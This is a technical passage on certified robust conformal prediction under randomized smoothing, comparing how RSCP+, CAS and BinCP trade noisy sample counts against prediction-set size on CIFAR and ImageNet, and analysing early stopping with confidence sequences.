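This explains why RSCP+ failed completely without PTT. The original scores presumably put the threshold above 0.64, or so close to it that no label scored above the cutoff. More copies would eventually have helped, because the tolerable threshold approaches 1 as N grows. But it rises slowly near 1, and a threshold of 0.95 would need about 26,000 copies.

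The ImageNet results provide a check on this arithmetic. With PTT and Hoeffding's margin, all 50 splits were trivial at 256 copies, so the thresholds must have been above about 0.64. A wrong label that scores 1 on every noisy copy has no variation, so its Bernstein margin is 0.070, compared with 0.116 for Hoeffding's. The smaller margin raises the limit on the threshold to about 0.72, and nearly all the splits then gave usable sets. The thresholds must therefore have been between about 0.64 and 0.72 on nearly every split. With Bernstein's margin, the limit is about 0.56 at 128 copies, which is below that range, and about 0.82 at 512, which is well above it. This is consistent with the measured average set sizes of 1,000 labels at 128 copies and 19.68 at 512.

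### How much of the early gain is escape from collapse?

Calibration thresholds vary between random splits, so near the limit some splits give trivial predictions while others don't. A few trivial splits can badly distort the average set size. With 256 copies, Yan and colleagues report a mean and standard deviation across 50 splits of 26.06 ± 15.48 labels on CIFAR-100 and 59.12 ± 135.87 on ImageNet, compared with a standard deviation of only 0.051 on CIFAR-10. They attribute the large deviations to trivial predictions among the 50 runs, but don't say how many there were.

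The means and standard deviations are enough to work out how many splits were trivial. On CIFAR-100, the averages of the 50 splits add up to 1,303 labels. If two splits were trivial, they contributed 100 labels each, and the other 48 averaged 23.0. The standard deviation would then be about 15, close to the published 15.48. One trivial split would give about 11, and three would give about 19.

The ImageNet results are consistent with one trivial split out of 50. That split would account for 1,000 of the 2,956 labels, leaving an average of 39.9 for each of the other 49 splits. The standard deviation across all 50 would then be about 135, compared with over 190 if two splits were trivial.

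At 512 copies on ImageNet, no split could have been trivial, because a single trivial split would have added 20 labels to the average, which was only 19.68. On CIFAR-100, the average at 512 copies doesn't rule out a trivial split, but one is unlikely because the other 49 splits would then have averaged 11.8 labels, less than the 12.43 measured with twice as many copies.

With the inferred trivial splits removed at 256 copies, the curves look like this:

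| Copies per picture (N) | CIFAR-100, published | CIFAR-100, without trivial splits | ImageNet, published | ImageNet, without trivial splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 26.06 | about 23.0 | 59.12 | about 39.9 |
| 512 | 13.60 | 13.60 | 19.68 | 19.68 |
| 1,024 | 12.43 | 12.43 | 10.34 | 10.34 |

According to the published averages, doubling the number of samples from 256 to 512 shrank the ImageNet prediction set by 39 labels. About half of that reduction came from one split that stopped being trivial. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding share was about a quarter.

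The remaining shrinkage is real, and on ImageNet it is still faster than 1/√N, since the average set size roughly halves each time N doubles. This is probably because PTT gives most wrong labels scores close to 1. When the cutoff is just below 1, lowering it slightly excludes many of them. Once the cutoff is below most of these scores, lowering it further excludes few more labels, and the curve flattens as it does on CIFAR-10.

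A user normally calibrates once, so either every picture gets a reasonable set or every picture gets the whole list of labels. The 2% or 4% share of trivial splits is therefore a share of calibrations, not of pictures, and an average such as 59.12 describes neither outcome. More copies remove the risk, as Yan and colleagues note, and a tighter margin can too. With the adaptive score on ImageNet, Hoeffding's margin gave 94.66 ± 130.97 labels, which again fits one trivial split, with the others near 76. The Bernstein margin gave 70.87 ± 3.69 with the same 256 copies, which is too little variation for any split to have been trivial.

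Retraining can also reduce the average set size. Yan and colleagues retrained the last layer of the CIFAR-100 network with a procedure that imitates robust calibration on every training batch. The average at 256 copies fell to 18.30 ± 1.08, with no sign of a trivial split. Doubling the copies without retraining gave a smaller average, 13.60, but the extra copies must be processed for every picture. Retraining is done only once, and took about an hour and a half on two graphics cards for the similar CIFAR-10 run. On CIFAR-10, however, retraining didn't reduce the average.

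### With few samples, the best noise strength changes

The sample count also affects how much noise to add. Yan and colleagues kept the radius at 0.125 on CIFAR-10 and varied σ, using PTT, 256 copies and, for RSCP+, the Bernstein margin:

| Noise strength σ | r/σ | Uncorrected RSCP | RSCP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1 | 1.622 | 3.341 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.779 | 2.152 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.244 | 2.916 |
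| 1 | 0.125 | 3.434 | 4.663 |

Without the correction, the weakest noise gives the smallest sets, because the classifier gets clearer pictures. The correction doubles the size of those sets and makes σ = 0.25 the best choice, probably because weak noise leaves the method much closer to collapse. By the formula for the tolerable threshold, the limit for 256 copies with the Bernstein margin is about 0.57 at r/σ = 1, compared with 0.72 at r/σ = 0.5. More copies shrink the margin, so a user who can process many of them could use weaker noise and also benefit from clearer pictures.

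The table also shows that the Bernstein margin reduces the average set size on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 from 2.294 to 2.152 with no extra passes. That is about 70% of the reduction from doubling the copies to 512.

### How far the numbers carry over

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski object that these experiments used 5,250 of the 10,000 labelled CIFAR-10 test pictures for PTT and calibration, far more than a user with few labels would have. The objection matters especially for the collapse. The random error of a calibration threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of calibration pictures, and PTT increases this error by spreading the scores thinly around the threshold. With 180 calibration pictures instead of 4,750, the threshold would vary about five times as much, and trivial sets would be more common at the same N.

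The standard deviations published for the 50 splits also understate the variation, because Yan and colleagues used the same 500 extra pictures for PTT in every split. With 500 pictures, the 90% mark where PTT places its step has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A step placed too low makes more true labels fail on their noisy copies, which raises the threshold towards the limit.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also point out that PTT can give different images tied scores. Ties don't threaten coverage, but they can make the threshold more cautious than necessary. When they reran RSCP+ with PTT on CIFAR-10, they broke ties with a tiny random number, used about 380 labelled images in total (200 of them for PTT) and took 2,000 copies per image. Their method, BinCP, still returned smaller sets, and it needs only about 150 copies on CIFAR-10. By mid-2025, Zargarbashi and colleagues were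 describing about 100 passes per input as typical of the best methods that use many samples. With that many passes, RSCP+ with PTT had returned all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

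## Why do some methods need far fewer samples for the same set size?

RSCP+ needs many samples because it sets its margins with Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the noisy scores lie between 0 and 1. The margins therefore have to be wide enough to cover the most erratic scores possible. Other methods need fewer samples because they measure how much the scores vary, or because they reduce each score to a yes or a no, which is easier to estimate. On CIFAR-10, the yes-or-no method BinCP returns small sets with about 150 samples per picture, whereas CAS, the best method before it, needs about 2,000.

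### A margin based on the observed variance

The empirical Bernstein margin, which narrows when the noisy scores vary little, cut the average RSCP+ set on CIFAR-10 from 2.294 labels to 2.152 at 256 noisy copies. Yan and colleagues could use it only for the test image as received, because the clean version is not available to measure. The variance measured on the altered image cannot replace the clean image's variance, because the attack may have changed it.

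Even on the test side, the Bernstein margin is sometimes wider than Hoeffding's. Part of it does not depend on the variance, and with 256 copies and β = 0.001 that part alone is 0.070. After PTT, almost every noisy score is close to 0 or 1, so a label with an average score of 0.5 has a large variance and a Bernstein margin of 0.19, compared with 0.116 for Hoeffding's. The Bernstein margin is narrower only for averages above about 0.96 or below about 0.04. Using it still shrinks the sets because most wrong labels have averages close to 1.

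### CAS: using the whole distribution of scores

RSCP and RSCP+ use only the mean of the noisy scores. CAS ("CDF-aware sets") uses the scores' whole cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the share of scores at or below each value.

Suppose cat and dog both have a smoothed score of 0.5, and r/σ is 0.5. Half of the noisy copies score 0 for cat and the other half score 1, while every copy scores 0.5 for dog. A bound based on the mean allows both scores to rise to 0.69, which is far too cautious for dog. Gaussian noise around the altered picture reaches the same points as noise around the clean one, only with different probabilities, so if no point scores above 0.5 for dog, no attack can raise the average above 0.5.

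CAS turns this into a general rule in three steps:

1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, and find the share of noisy scores above each bin edge.
2. Raise each share q to Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). The smoothing bound applies because "above this edge" is itself a function that equals 0 or 1.
3. Compute the highest mean that fits the raised shares, by treating every score as if it were at the upper end of its bin.

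With narrow bins, the limit is about 0.5 for dog and still 0.69 for cat.

Estimating the shares from N copies loses some of this advantage. CAS uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which bounds the error at all bin edges at once. Its margin is √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), where δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. Like Hoeffding's margin, it does not narrow when the scores are close together.

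With δ = 1/40,000, which is realistic for reasons given below, the margin for 2,000 copies is 0.053. Even if no copy scored above 0.5 for dog, the true share above 0.5 could be as high as 0.053, and an attacker could raise it to 0.13. The highest possible mean score for dog is then about 0.57. With 150 copies it is about 0.68, nearly as high as the 0.69 that the mean-based bound gives with unlimited copies. Knowing the distribution therefore helps most when there are many samples. Zargarbashi and colleagues used 10,000 copies per picture, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that the correction makes CAS sets significantly larger when there are fewer than about 2,000 copies.

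### Certifying at calibration time

CAS can also apply its certificate at a different stage. A test-time certificate, such as the one in RSCP, works backwards from the incoming picture to the lowest score that each label could have had on the clean version. A calibration-time certificate works forwards from the calibration pictures:

1. For each calibration picture, compute the highest score that an attacker could give the true label.
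2. Sort these worst-case scores and find the threshold in the usual conformal way.
3. For a new picture, keep every label whose smoothed score is at or below this threshold, without any further allowance for an attack.

The worst-case scores of the calibration pictures and the clean test picture are exchangeable, so the test picture's worst-case score is at or below the threshold with 90% probability. The score of the picture the model actually receives can't be higher than this worst case.

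This method needs one bound per calibration image, instead of one for every label of every new image. Zargarbashi and colleagues timed both versions on CIFAR-10 with 204 calibration images and 100 test images, and the total time fell from 3.08 seconds to 0.94 seconds. Both versions need the same number of forward passes, so the method would save little time overall with a large network.

The effect on the margins matters more. The user has the clean calibration pictures, so no unseen picture requires Hoeffding's margin any longer. In the experiments, CAS gave much smaller corrected sets with calibration-time certificates than with test-time ones, while RSCP did about equally well with either. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain that the DKW margin does the most harm when scores cluster at one end of the scale, as they do for unlikely labels. A test-time certificate applies that margin to every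 wrong label, whereas a calibration-time certificate applies it only to true labels, whose scores are more spread out. For the labels of the incoming picture, the calibration-time certificate uses a Bernstein margin, which is narrow for clustered scores.

The disadvantage is that the bounds for all the calibration pictures have to hold at once. CAS sets a total failure allowance η and calibrates at 1−α+η to compensate. It divides half of η among the calibration pictures and the other half among the test picture's labels. With η = 0.01 and 200 calibration pictures, each calibration picture gets 0.005/200, or 1/40,000. This makes the DKW margin 37% wider than if a single bound had the whole 0.005, and offsetting that would take nearly twice as many copies.

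### BinCP: a yes or a no from each copy

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski presented BinCP, or binarized conformal prediction, at the ICLR conference in 2025. It discards most of the information that CAS collects. For each noisy copy, BinCP records only whether a label's nonconformity score is at or below a threshold τ. If so, the copy counts as a yes for that label. PTT had already made scores nearly yes-or-no, but it needed extra labelled pictures to decide where to put the step. BinCP finds τ from the calibration set:

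1. Choose a yes share p in advance. The experiments on pictures used p = 0.6.
2. For each calibration picture, find the lowest threshold at which at least 60% of the noisy copies are a yes for the true label.
3. Sort these thresholds and take the one at the usual conformal position as τ. About 90% of true labels then get a yes on at least 60% of their copies.
4. Reduce 0.6 to allow for sampling error, and then reduce the result, p, to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) to allow for the attacker.
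5. For a new picture, find each label's yes share and add a margin for sampling error. Keep the label if the result reaches the reduced value from step 4.

Step 4 has a minus sign because the attacker now wants to lower the true label's yes share, whereas the attacks described earlier raised its nonconformity score.

The procedure computes only one certificate, in step 4. A test-time version would instead raise every label's yes share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(share) + r/σ) and compare it with p. Lowering p once gives exactly the same sets because the two formulas are inverses of each other. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski proved that this also holds for several other kinds of noise. Using a single certificate reduces the arithmetic but not the number of forward passes.

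The saving in samples comes from the margins in steps 4 and 5. The number of yeses among N independent copies follows a binomial distribution, which depends only on N and the true yes probability. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses that distribution directly. After 90 yeses in 150 copies, its lower end is the yes probability at which the chance of getting 90 or more yeses equals the permitted chance of failure. The interval excludes lower probabilities because they would make 90 or more yeses even less likely. The upper end is found the same way, using the chance of 90 or fewer yeses.

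With yes-or-no outcomes, scores also don't have to lie between 0 and 1, so BinCP can use a network's raw outputs, for example. In the CIFAR-10 tests, however, the ordinary softmax score gave smaller sets at every radius.

### An example with 150 and 2,000 copies

Let p = 0.6, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, so r/σ is again 0.5. Suppose there are 200 calibration pictures and 10 labels, with η = 0.01. BinCP divides η equally among the 210 bounds, so each may fail with probability 1 in 21,000.

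With 150 copies, the calculation runs as follows:

1. A yes share of 0.6 is 90 yeses out of 150. The lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.438.
2. The certificate reduces this to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.438) − 0.5) = Φ(−0.156 − 0.5) = 0.256.
3. A label stays in the set if the upper end of its own interval is at least 0.256. That takes 19 yeses out of 150, or 13%.

The same steps with more copies give a much stricter test:

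| | 150 copies | 2,000 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes share used in calibration | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| After the margin for sampling error | 0.438 | 0.557 | 0.600 |
| After the allowance for an attacker | 0.256 | 0.360 | 0.403 |
| Yes share that a label needs | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Using 150 copies instead of 2,000 adds to the prediction set only the labels whose yes share is between about 13% and 32%. If the classifier rates most wrong labels as implausible on nearly every noisy copy, few labels fall in that range and the set hardly grows. This is probably why 150 copies are enough on CIFAR-10.

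### Where the exact interval helps most

Clopper-Pearson is only slightly better than Hoeffding's inequality for yes shares near the middle of the scale. In the example with 150 copies, Hoeffding's inequality would have reduced 0.6 to 0.418 instead of 0.438. Clopper-Pearson's advantage is larger for small yes shares, because a rare event varies less from sample to sample. With Hoeffding's margin in both places, a label would have needed only 9 yeses out of 150 instead of 19.

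The difference matters a lot when the radius is large compared with the noise. At r/σ = 2 and 2,000 copies, the certificate reduces the required yes share to about 0.03. Hoeffding's margin is 0.05, so even a label with no yeses would stay in, and every set would contain every label. With Clopper-Pearson, a label needs at least 35 yeses out of 2,000 to stay in.

BinCP also gives trivial sets if the radius is too large. The upper end of the interval for a label with no yeses is 1 − δ^(1/N), where δ is the permitted chance of failure for one bound. In the example this is 0.064 for 150 copies and 0.005 for 2,000. Every label therefore enters the set once r/σ exceeds about 1.4 with 150 copies, or about 2.7 with 2,000. In published CIFAR-10 runs with 2,000 copies and the noise strength matched to the classifier's training, BinCP gave useful sets when r/σ was about 2 but all ten labels when it was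 3 or more, which fits this calculation. By the same calculation, 150 copies at σ = 0.25 can certify a radius of at most about 0.34.

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also compared the intervals on simulated scores that followed a bell curve centred on 0.5. With thresholds of 0.6 and above, the Clopper-Pearson error with 100 samples was smaller than the Bernstein error with 250. This comparison is suggestive, but the Clopper-Pearson error is in a share of copies and the Bernstein error is in an average score. An error of 0.05 may let in many labels on one scale and few on the other, so comparing set sizes is a fairer test.

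### Set sizes on CIFAR-10

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski compared BinCP with CAS using the same noise-trained classifiers and 100 randomly chosen calibration sets of 100 to 250 images. BinCP used 150 noisy copies of each image, which required about a thirteenth as many forward passes as CAS, though the researchers still consider 150 passes per image computationally intensive.

Most of their comparisons gave both methods 2,000 copies, which they describe as favourable to CAS. With σ = 0.25 and a 90% target, the results were:

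| Radius r | BinCP set size | BinCP coverage | CAS set size | CAS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 2.05 | 95.3% |
| 0.12 | 1.95 | 95.0% | 2.18 | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 2.39 | 96.9% | 2.79 | 97.9% |
| 0.37 | 2.86 | 98.1% | 3.87 | 99.1% |
| 0.50 | 3.48 | 98.9% | 7.82 | 99.9% |

At small radii, BinCP's sets are about a tenth smaller than CAS's. At r = 0.5 they are less than half the size, mainly because CAS is close to collapse there. Adding more noise avoids this. With σ = 0.5 and a classifier trained for that noise, CAS's sets average 4.22 labels at the same radius, and BinCP's average 3.52. If each method uses the better of the two noise strengths, BinCP's sets average 3.48 labels, 17% fewer than CAS's 4.22.

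BinCP's advantage over CAS is larger at a 95% target, where the conformal threshold has to be loose enough to include harder images. At r = 0.5, BinCP's best result is 4.51 labels, compared with 6.44 for CAS.

### What the coverage overshoot shows

Both methods covered far more than the required 90%. Some overshoot is unavoidable because the table evidently reports coverage on clean images. The sets must be large enough to contain the true label under the worst possible attack, so they contain it more often when there is no attack, and the overshoot grows with the radius.

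Ordinary conformal prediction gives both a lower and an upper bound on coverage, but Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that their robust guarantee gives only the lower bound. An attacker can alter each picture differently, which breaks the exchangeability that the upper bound depends on. A robust method can therefore produce much larger sets than necessary and still satisfy its guarantee.

Comparing CAS with BinCP shows some of that waste. At r = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, CAS covers one more true label per 100 pictures than BinCP, but its prediction sets for those pictures contain about 430 more labels in total. BinCP certifies the same coverage without the extra labels, so robustness doesn't require them.

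BinCP's own 98.9% is harder to interpret because it reflects protection against real attacks, an allowance for a worst-case function that the actual network may not resemble, and the sampling margins. Only the sampling margins shrink with more copies. Comparing corrected and uncorrected sets would show how much they contribute.

### Does BinCP also beat RSCP+?

The published averages don't establish which methods need fewer samples for the same set size. RSCP+ with PTT averaged 1.87 labels on CIFAR-10 with 2,048 copies at r = 0.125. BinCP averaged 1.95 with 2,000 copies at r = 0.12, using the same noise strength and the same kind of score. With only 256 copies and the Bernstein margin, RSCP+ averaged 2.15, slightly below the CAS average with 2,000.

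However, RSCP+ had far more labelled data. When Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reran it with about 380 labelled pictures instead of 5,250, BinCP produced the smaller sets. PTT had only 200 of the 380 for estimating the 90% mark where it puts its step, so the estimate had a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 1.3 in the original experiments. BinCP doesn't need this estimate.

The rerun supports using BinCP when labels are few, but it doesn't show which method is better with thousands of labels. More calibration pictures would add more bounds to BinCP's union bound, but going from 200 pictures to 5,250 would widen a Hoeffding-type margin by only about 15%. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski also combined the methods by using the PTT score inside BinCP, which made the sets slightly smaller at larger radii.

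### Why are a thousand labels so much harder?

On ImageNet with 2,000 copies and a 90% target, corrected CAS returned all 1,000 labels. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski therefore lowered the target to 85% to compare how CAS and BinCP respond to the number of copies. BinCP gave smaller sets, but the gap narrowed as the number of copies grew. The same narrowing occurred on CIFAR-10.

Without the finite-sample correction, BinCP and CAS gave nearly the same set sizes on ImageNet. The correction made CAS's sets far larger but BinCP's not much larger. Most of BinCP's advantage on ImageNet therefore comes from a smaller correction for sampling error, and little from a tighter allowance for the attacker.

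The correction's large effect on ImageNet doesn't seem to come mainly from the union bound having to cover 1,000 labels, although Zargarbashi and Bojchevski suggest this explanation. A Hoeffding-type margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of bounds. In the BinCP example, going from 10 labels to 1,000 increases the number of bounds from 210 to 1,200, which widens the margin by 8%. With 2,000 copies, this lowers the yes share a label needs only from about 32% to 31%.

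CAS is more sensitive to the number of labels because it reserves half of η for them. With 2,000 copies and η = 0.01, a wrong label that gets almost the same score on every copy has a Bernstein margin of 0.010 if there are 10 labels and 0.016 if there are 1,000. The increase is noticeable but hardly enough to turn a useful set into the full list of labels.

The RSCP+ results are further evidence against the explanation. RSCP+ uses no union bound over labels, yet with Hoeffding's margin and the one-minus-softmax score it returned every ImageNet label at 256 copies.

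A more likely cause is that scores are closer together when there are many labels. Softmax outputs add up to 1, so the average output per label is 0.1 with ten labels and 0.001 with a thousand. A margin of 0.010 is small compared with 0.1 but ten times as large as 0.001. If the true label of a difficult picture has an average output of 0.01, a method that estimates averages to within 0.010 can't distinguish it from hundreds of labels with outputs near zero.

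BinCP avoids much of this problem because its margin applies to a share of the noisy copies rather than to the softmax output. The threshold τ can separate an output of 0.01 from one of 0.001 as easily as 0.6 from 0.1, provided that the noisy copies consistently fall on the right side of it. This may also explain a result on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was trained for noise of σ = 0.12 but the smoothing used σ = 0.25. CAS returned all ten labels at every radius, even 0.06, while BinCP returned an average of 4.9 labels at 0.06.

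The same error rate also adds more wrong labels to the prediction set when there are more classes. A margin that lets in 1% of the wrong labels adds about 0.1 labels per picture on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet.

The union bound over labels appears to be unnecessary because, as in the proof for RSCP+, only the true label's bound has to hold. The user doesn't know the true label, but it is fixed before the method draws any noise. CAS and BinCP could therefore stop dividing η among the labels, which would narrow their margins slightly without more forward passes.

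## Can sampling stop early, as it can when a single label is certified?

Sampling could probably stop early for certified prediction sets too, but as of December 2026 no published method seems to do this. For single labels, stopping early has cut the average from 100,000 noisy copies per picture to a few thousand, and in some cases to a few hundred. The same statistical methods would work for prediction sets but would save less, because the best prediction-set methods already use only about a hundred copies.

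### Certifying one label

The older problem is to certify a single label. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the network gives to the largest share of noisy copies of a picture, and the user wants to know how far an attacker could move the picture without changing that label. If the label's exact share p is above one half, this radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), the distance at which the worst possible attack would bring the share down to one half. For example, a share of 0.84 gives a radius of about σ.

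Cohen and colleagues estimate the share in four steps:

1. Run 100 noisy copies and pick the most frequent label.
2. Run 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the exact share that holds with 99.9% probability.
4. If the bound is above one half, report σΦ⁻¹ of the bound as the radius. Otherwise, decline to answer.

The second step needs fresh copies because a label chosen for its high count in one batch tends to have an inflated count there.

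The number of copies limits the radius, however robust the classifier is. If the exact share is p, all N copies agree with probability p^N. Even a unanimous result therefore can't rule out any p for which p^N is above α, where α is here the allowed failure probability of 0.001 and not the 10% of a prediction set. The lower bound can be at most α^(1/N), and the radius at most σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)):

| Copies per picture (N) | Highest possible lower bound | Largest radius |
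|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |

*Accelerated Smoothing* (Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta, 2024) certified CIFAR-10 pictures at σ = 0.25. With 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, 43% of the test pictures got the right label and a radius of at least 0.5. With 100 copies, none did, because the cap on the radius was 0.375.

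With prediction sets, the user fixes the radius in advance, so using too few noisy copies adds labels to the sets instead of shrinking the radius. The number of copies limits the usable radius only when the radius is so large that every set contains every label.

### Why not just look at the results and stop?

A fixed count of 100,000 copies is unnecessarily high for most pictures. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, gives an example in which a label's true share is 0.5 and the test is whether it exceeds 0.4. After 1,000 copies, the chance of a wrong answer is about two in a billion, so the other 99,000 add nothing useful.

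But a 99.9% interval is as reliable as stated only if the user computes it once, at a sample count chosen beforehand. Someone who recomputes it after every copy and stops at the first favourable result has many chances to be misled. If the user keeps sampling and recomputing indefinitely, the interval will almost certainly miss the true share at some point.

Suppose a label's exact share is 0.70 and the label needs at least 0.60 to stay in the prediction set. After 150 copies, its observed share is at least 0.60 about 99.7% of the time. But a rule that drops the label as soon as its running share falls below 0.60 would drop it after the first copy 30% of the time.

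Adding copies to an inconclusive test causes the same problem. Voráček points out that a user who is still undecided after 100,000 copies has already used up the whole failure allowance and can't run another test.

### Staged tests

One solution is to plan a few checks in advance and divide the allowed failure probability among them. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, did this for a radius r that the user chooses beforehand. Each check tests whether the label's exact share exceeds Φ(r/σ), which is 0.84 when r equals σ.

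The procedure draws fresh copies in up to four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000. After each stage, it certifies the radius if the lower bound on the share is high enough, stops without certifying it if an upper bound shows that more copies are unlikely to help, and otherwise continues. By the union bound, each of the four tests may use only a quarter of α. This stricter level would lower the radius cap, so the last stage draws 20% more copies than the usual 100,000 to restore it.

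On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the savings for single networks were:

| Radius | Training | Pictures settled in the first stage | Pictures that needed the last stage | Reduction in copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | ordinary noise training | 75% | 3.0% | 20-fold |
| 0.25 | trained for consistent answers under noise | 85% | 1.8% | 34-fold |
| 0.75 | ordinary noise training | 49% | 10.2% | 5.9-fold |
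| 0.75 | trained for consistent answers under noise | 32% | 10.0% | 5.3-fold |

For groups of ten networks that vote together, the reduction reached 55-fold, with no loss of certified accuracy.

Most of the remaining computation goes to a few hard pictures. In the 34-fold case, the average was about 2,950 copies per picture, and the published shares imply that about 80% of all copies went to the 1.8% of pictures that reached the last stage. Stopping early saves less at larger radii because they require a share close to 1. At r = 0.75 the share has to exceed 0.9987, and proving that takes about 6,100 copies even if they all agree, so the first two stages can only reject.

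### Confidence sequences

Voráček's alternative is a confidence sequence, which lets the user check the result after each sampled copy. It gives one interval for each sample count, and with probability 1−α all of these intervals contain the true share. The user can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and still have a valid interval.

One way to build such a sequence is to compute a new interval each time the number of copies doubles. The first interval gets 1/2 of α, the next 1/6, then 1/12 and so on, so the total never exceeds α, however long the sampling lasts.

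The other way uses an imaginary betting game. For each candidate value p of the true share, a gambler starts with one unit and bets on whether each new copy will be a yes, at odds that would be fair if p were correct. The gambler stakes a fraction q of the money on yes and the rest on no, where q is roughly the share of yeses so far. A yes multiplies the money by q/p, and a no multiplies it by (1−q)/(1−p). In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 1/α units is at most α. With α = 0.001, the method therefore discards p at the 99.9% level once the gambler has 1,000 units.

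If every copy is a yes, this test, which can stop at any time, rules out a share of one half after 13 copies. A test with a sample count fixed in advance would need 10.

Voráček compared both versions with the staged test on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1. The average number of copies needed to decide whether a picture was robust at a given radius was:

| Radius | Staged test | Doubling method | Betting method |
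|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

In these runs, the doubling method actually updated its interval each time the count had grown by 10%. The results depend on the network. After Voráček retrained it, the betting method's average at radius 0.5 rose to 2,206, and the staged test's rose to 4,150.

These savings come from testing only whether the share is above or below a given value. Measuring the share precisely still takes many copies. When Voráček ran the betting method until the interval was narrower than 0.01, it used about 200,000 copies per picture.

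A more recent comparison in *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) fits this pattern. It ran two adaptive methods, one of them inspired by Voráček's, with a limit of 10,000 copies. On CIFAR-10 they used 5,883 and 7,281 copies on average. Both had to find each picture's radius instead of checking a preset one, which probably explains why they saved so little. Prediction sets have a preset radius, so they need only the check, which takes fewer copies.

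### Replacing the samples with a prediction

Another approach tries to avoid sampling at prediction time. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a second network, a surrogate, to predict from a clean picture how many of its 100,000 noisy copies would get each label. Certification time fell from 11.5 seconds to about 0.02 seconds per picture, but sampling for the training data took 180 to 190 hours.

The method then puts the predicted counts into the usual formula as if they were real counts, so the radius has no guarantee. It exceeded the sampled radius for 19% to 23% of test images, by about 30% on average. Some of those radii may still be correct, since the sampled radius is a conservative estimate. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a stronger mathematical basis.

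Park and colleagues used conformal prediction to account for the surrogate's errors. On held-out pictures, they measured how far the surrogate's predicted share exceeded a lower bound obtained by real sampling. They then subtracted a margin from the prediction, large enough to cover most of these errors. The share of pictures certified with the right label stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the result with 10,000 copies. However, the main comparison allowed each certificate to fail with a probability of 25%, compared with 0.1% for Cohen and colleagues. The surrogate also has to process 50,000 to 100,000 pictures before it saves as much computation as its training data took to produce.

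This approach is hard to use for prediction sets because the margin holds only for pictures exchangeable with the held-out ones, and the incoming picture may already have been attacked. The surrogate is an ordinary network that sees the picture without noise, so an attacker could search for a change that makes its prediction badly wrong.

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace the noisy passes with an approximate formula for how noise spreads the network's outputs. They derive the formula by treating the network's inner layers as linear around the picture, then draw random samples from it, which takes little compute. This cut compute almost tenfold on standard hardware, and up to 494-fold on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

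In Lin and colleagues' method, the confidence interval covers only the error from drawing samples from the formula. They argue that their certificates remain valid, but the guarantee for the real network depends on how accurate the formula is. The linear approximation is meant for small noise, but noise of σ = 0.25 on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 14, far more than the radii these methods certify.

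### How early stopping could work for prediction sets

Because no published method stops sampling early for certified sets, the design below is analysis and remains untested.

BinCP is the natural starting point because at test time it already compares a yes-or-no share with a cutoff. In the earlier example with r/σ = 0.5 and 2,000 copies per calibration picture, the true label's exact yes share on an attacked picture is at least 0.36, apart from the permitted failures. BinCP could run a confidence sequence for every label and drop a label once its whole interval is below 0.36.

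Keeping a label can't reduce coverage, so it requires no proof. The user could stop at any time, such as at a deadline, and return every label not yet dropped. Further sampling would only remove labels, so an early set would always contain the later one. The 2026 paper *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* uses a similar principle for networks that can stop after some of their layers. Its method ensures that every set it may return contains one fixed conformal set.

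As with BinCP's own margins, only the true label's bound matters, so the confidence sequence can use the whole failure allowance for the test picture, say half of η, or 0.005. With the betting method, the number of copies needed to drop a label would be roughly:

| Label's observed yes share | Copies needed to drop it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17 |
| 0.10 | 40 |
| 0.20 | 130 |
| 0.30 | 1,100 |
| 0.34 | 12,000 |

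Labels far from the cutoff take few samples to settle, but settling one label saves no compute because each pass scores every label. The passes continue until the last label is settled or the user gives up. If cat has a share of 0.95, dog 0.20 and every other label close to 0, the picture needs about 130 copies because dog takes the longest to settle. With a thousand labels, at least one is more likely to be close to the cutoff than with only a few.

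Flexible stopping also makes the test slightly weaker. With a limit of 2,000 copies, the confidence sequence would drop labels with an observed share below about 31%, while a single test at 2,000 copies with the same failure allowance would drop those below about 33%.

### What exchangeability allows

In this design, the test picture can stop early while the calibration pictures keep a fixed number of copies. Calibration gives a statement about the true label's exact share, and the confidence sequence then estimates that share for the test picture as received. RSCP+ would also allow this, because the clean estimate in its proof is never computed and can be assumed to use the same number of samples as calibration. Only the last step of the proof, from the altered picture's exact score to its estimate, would need a confidence sequence instead of Hoeffding's inequality.

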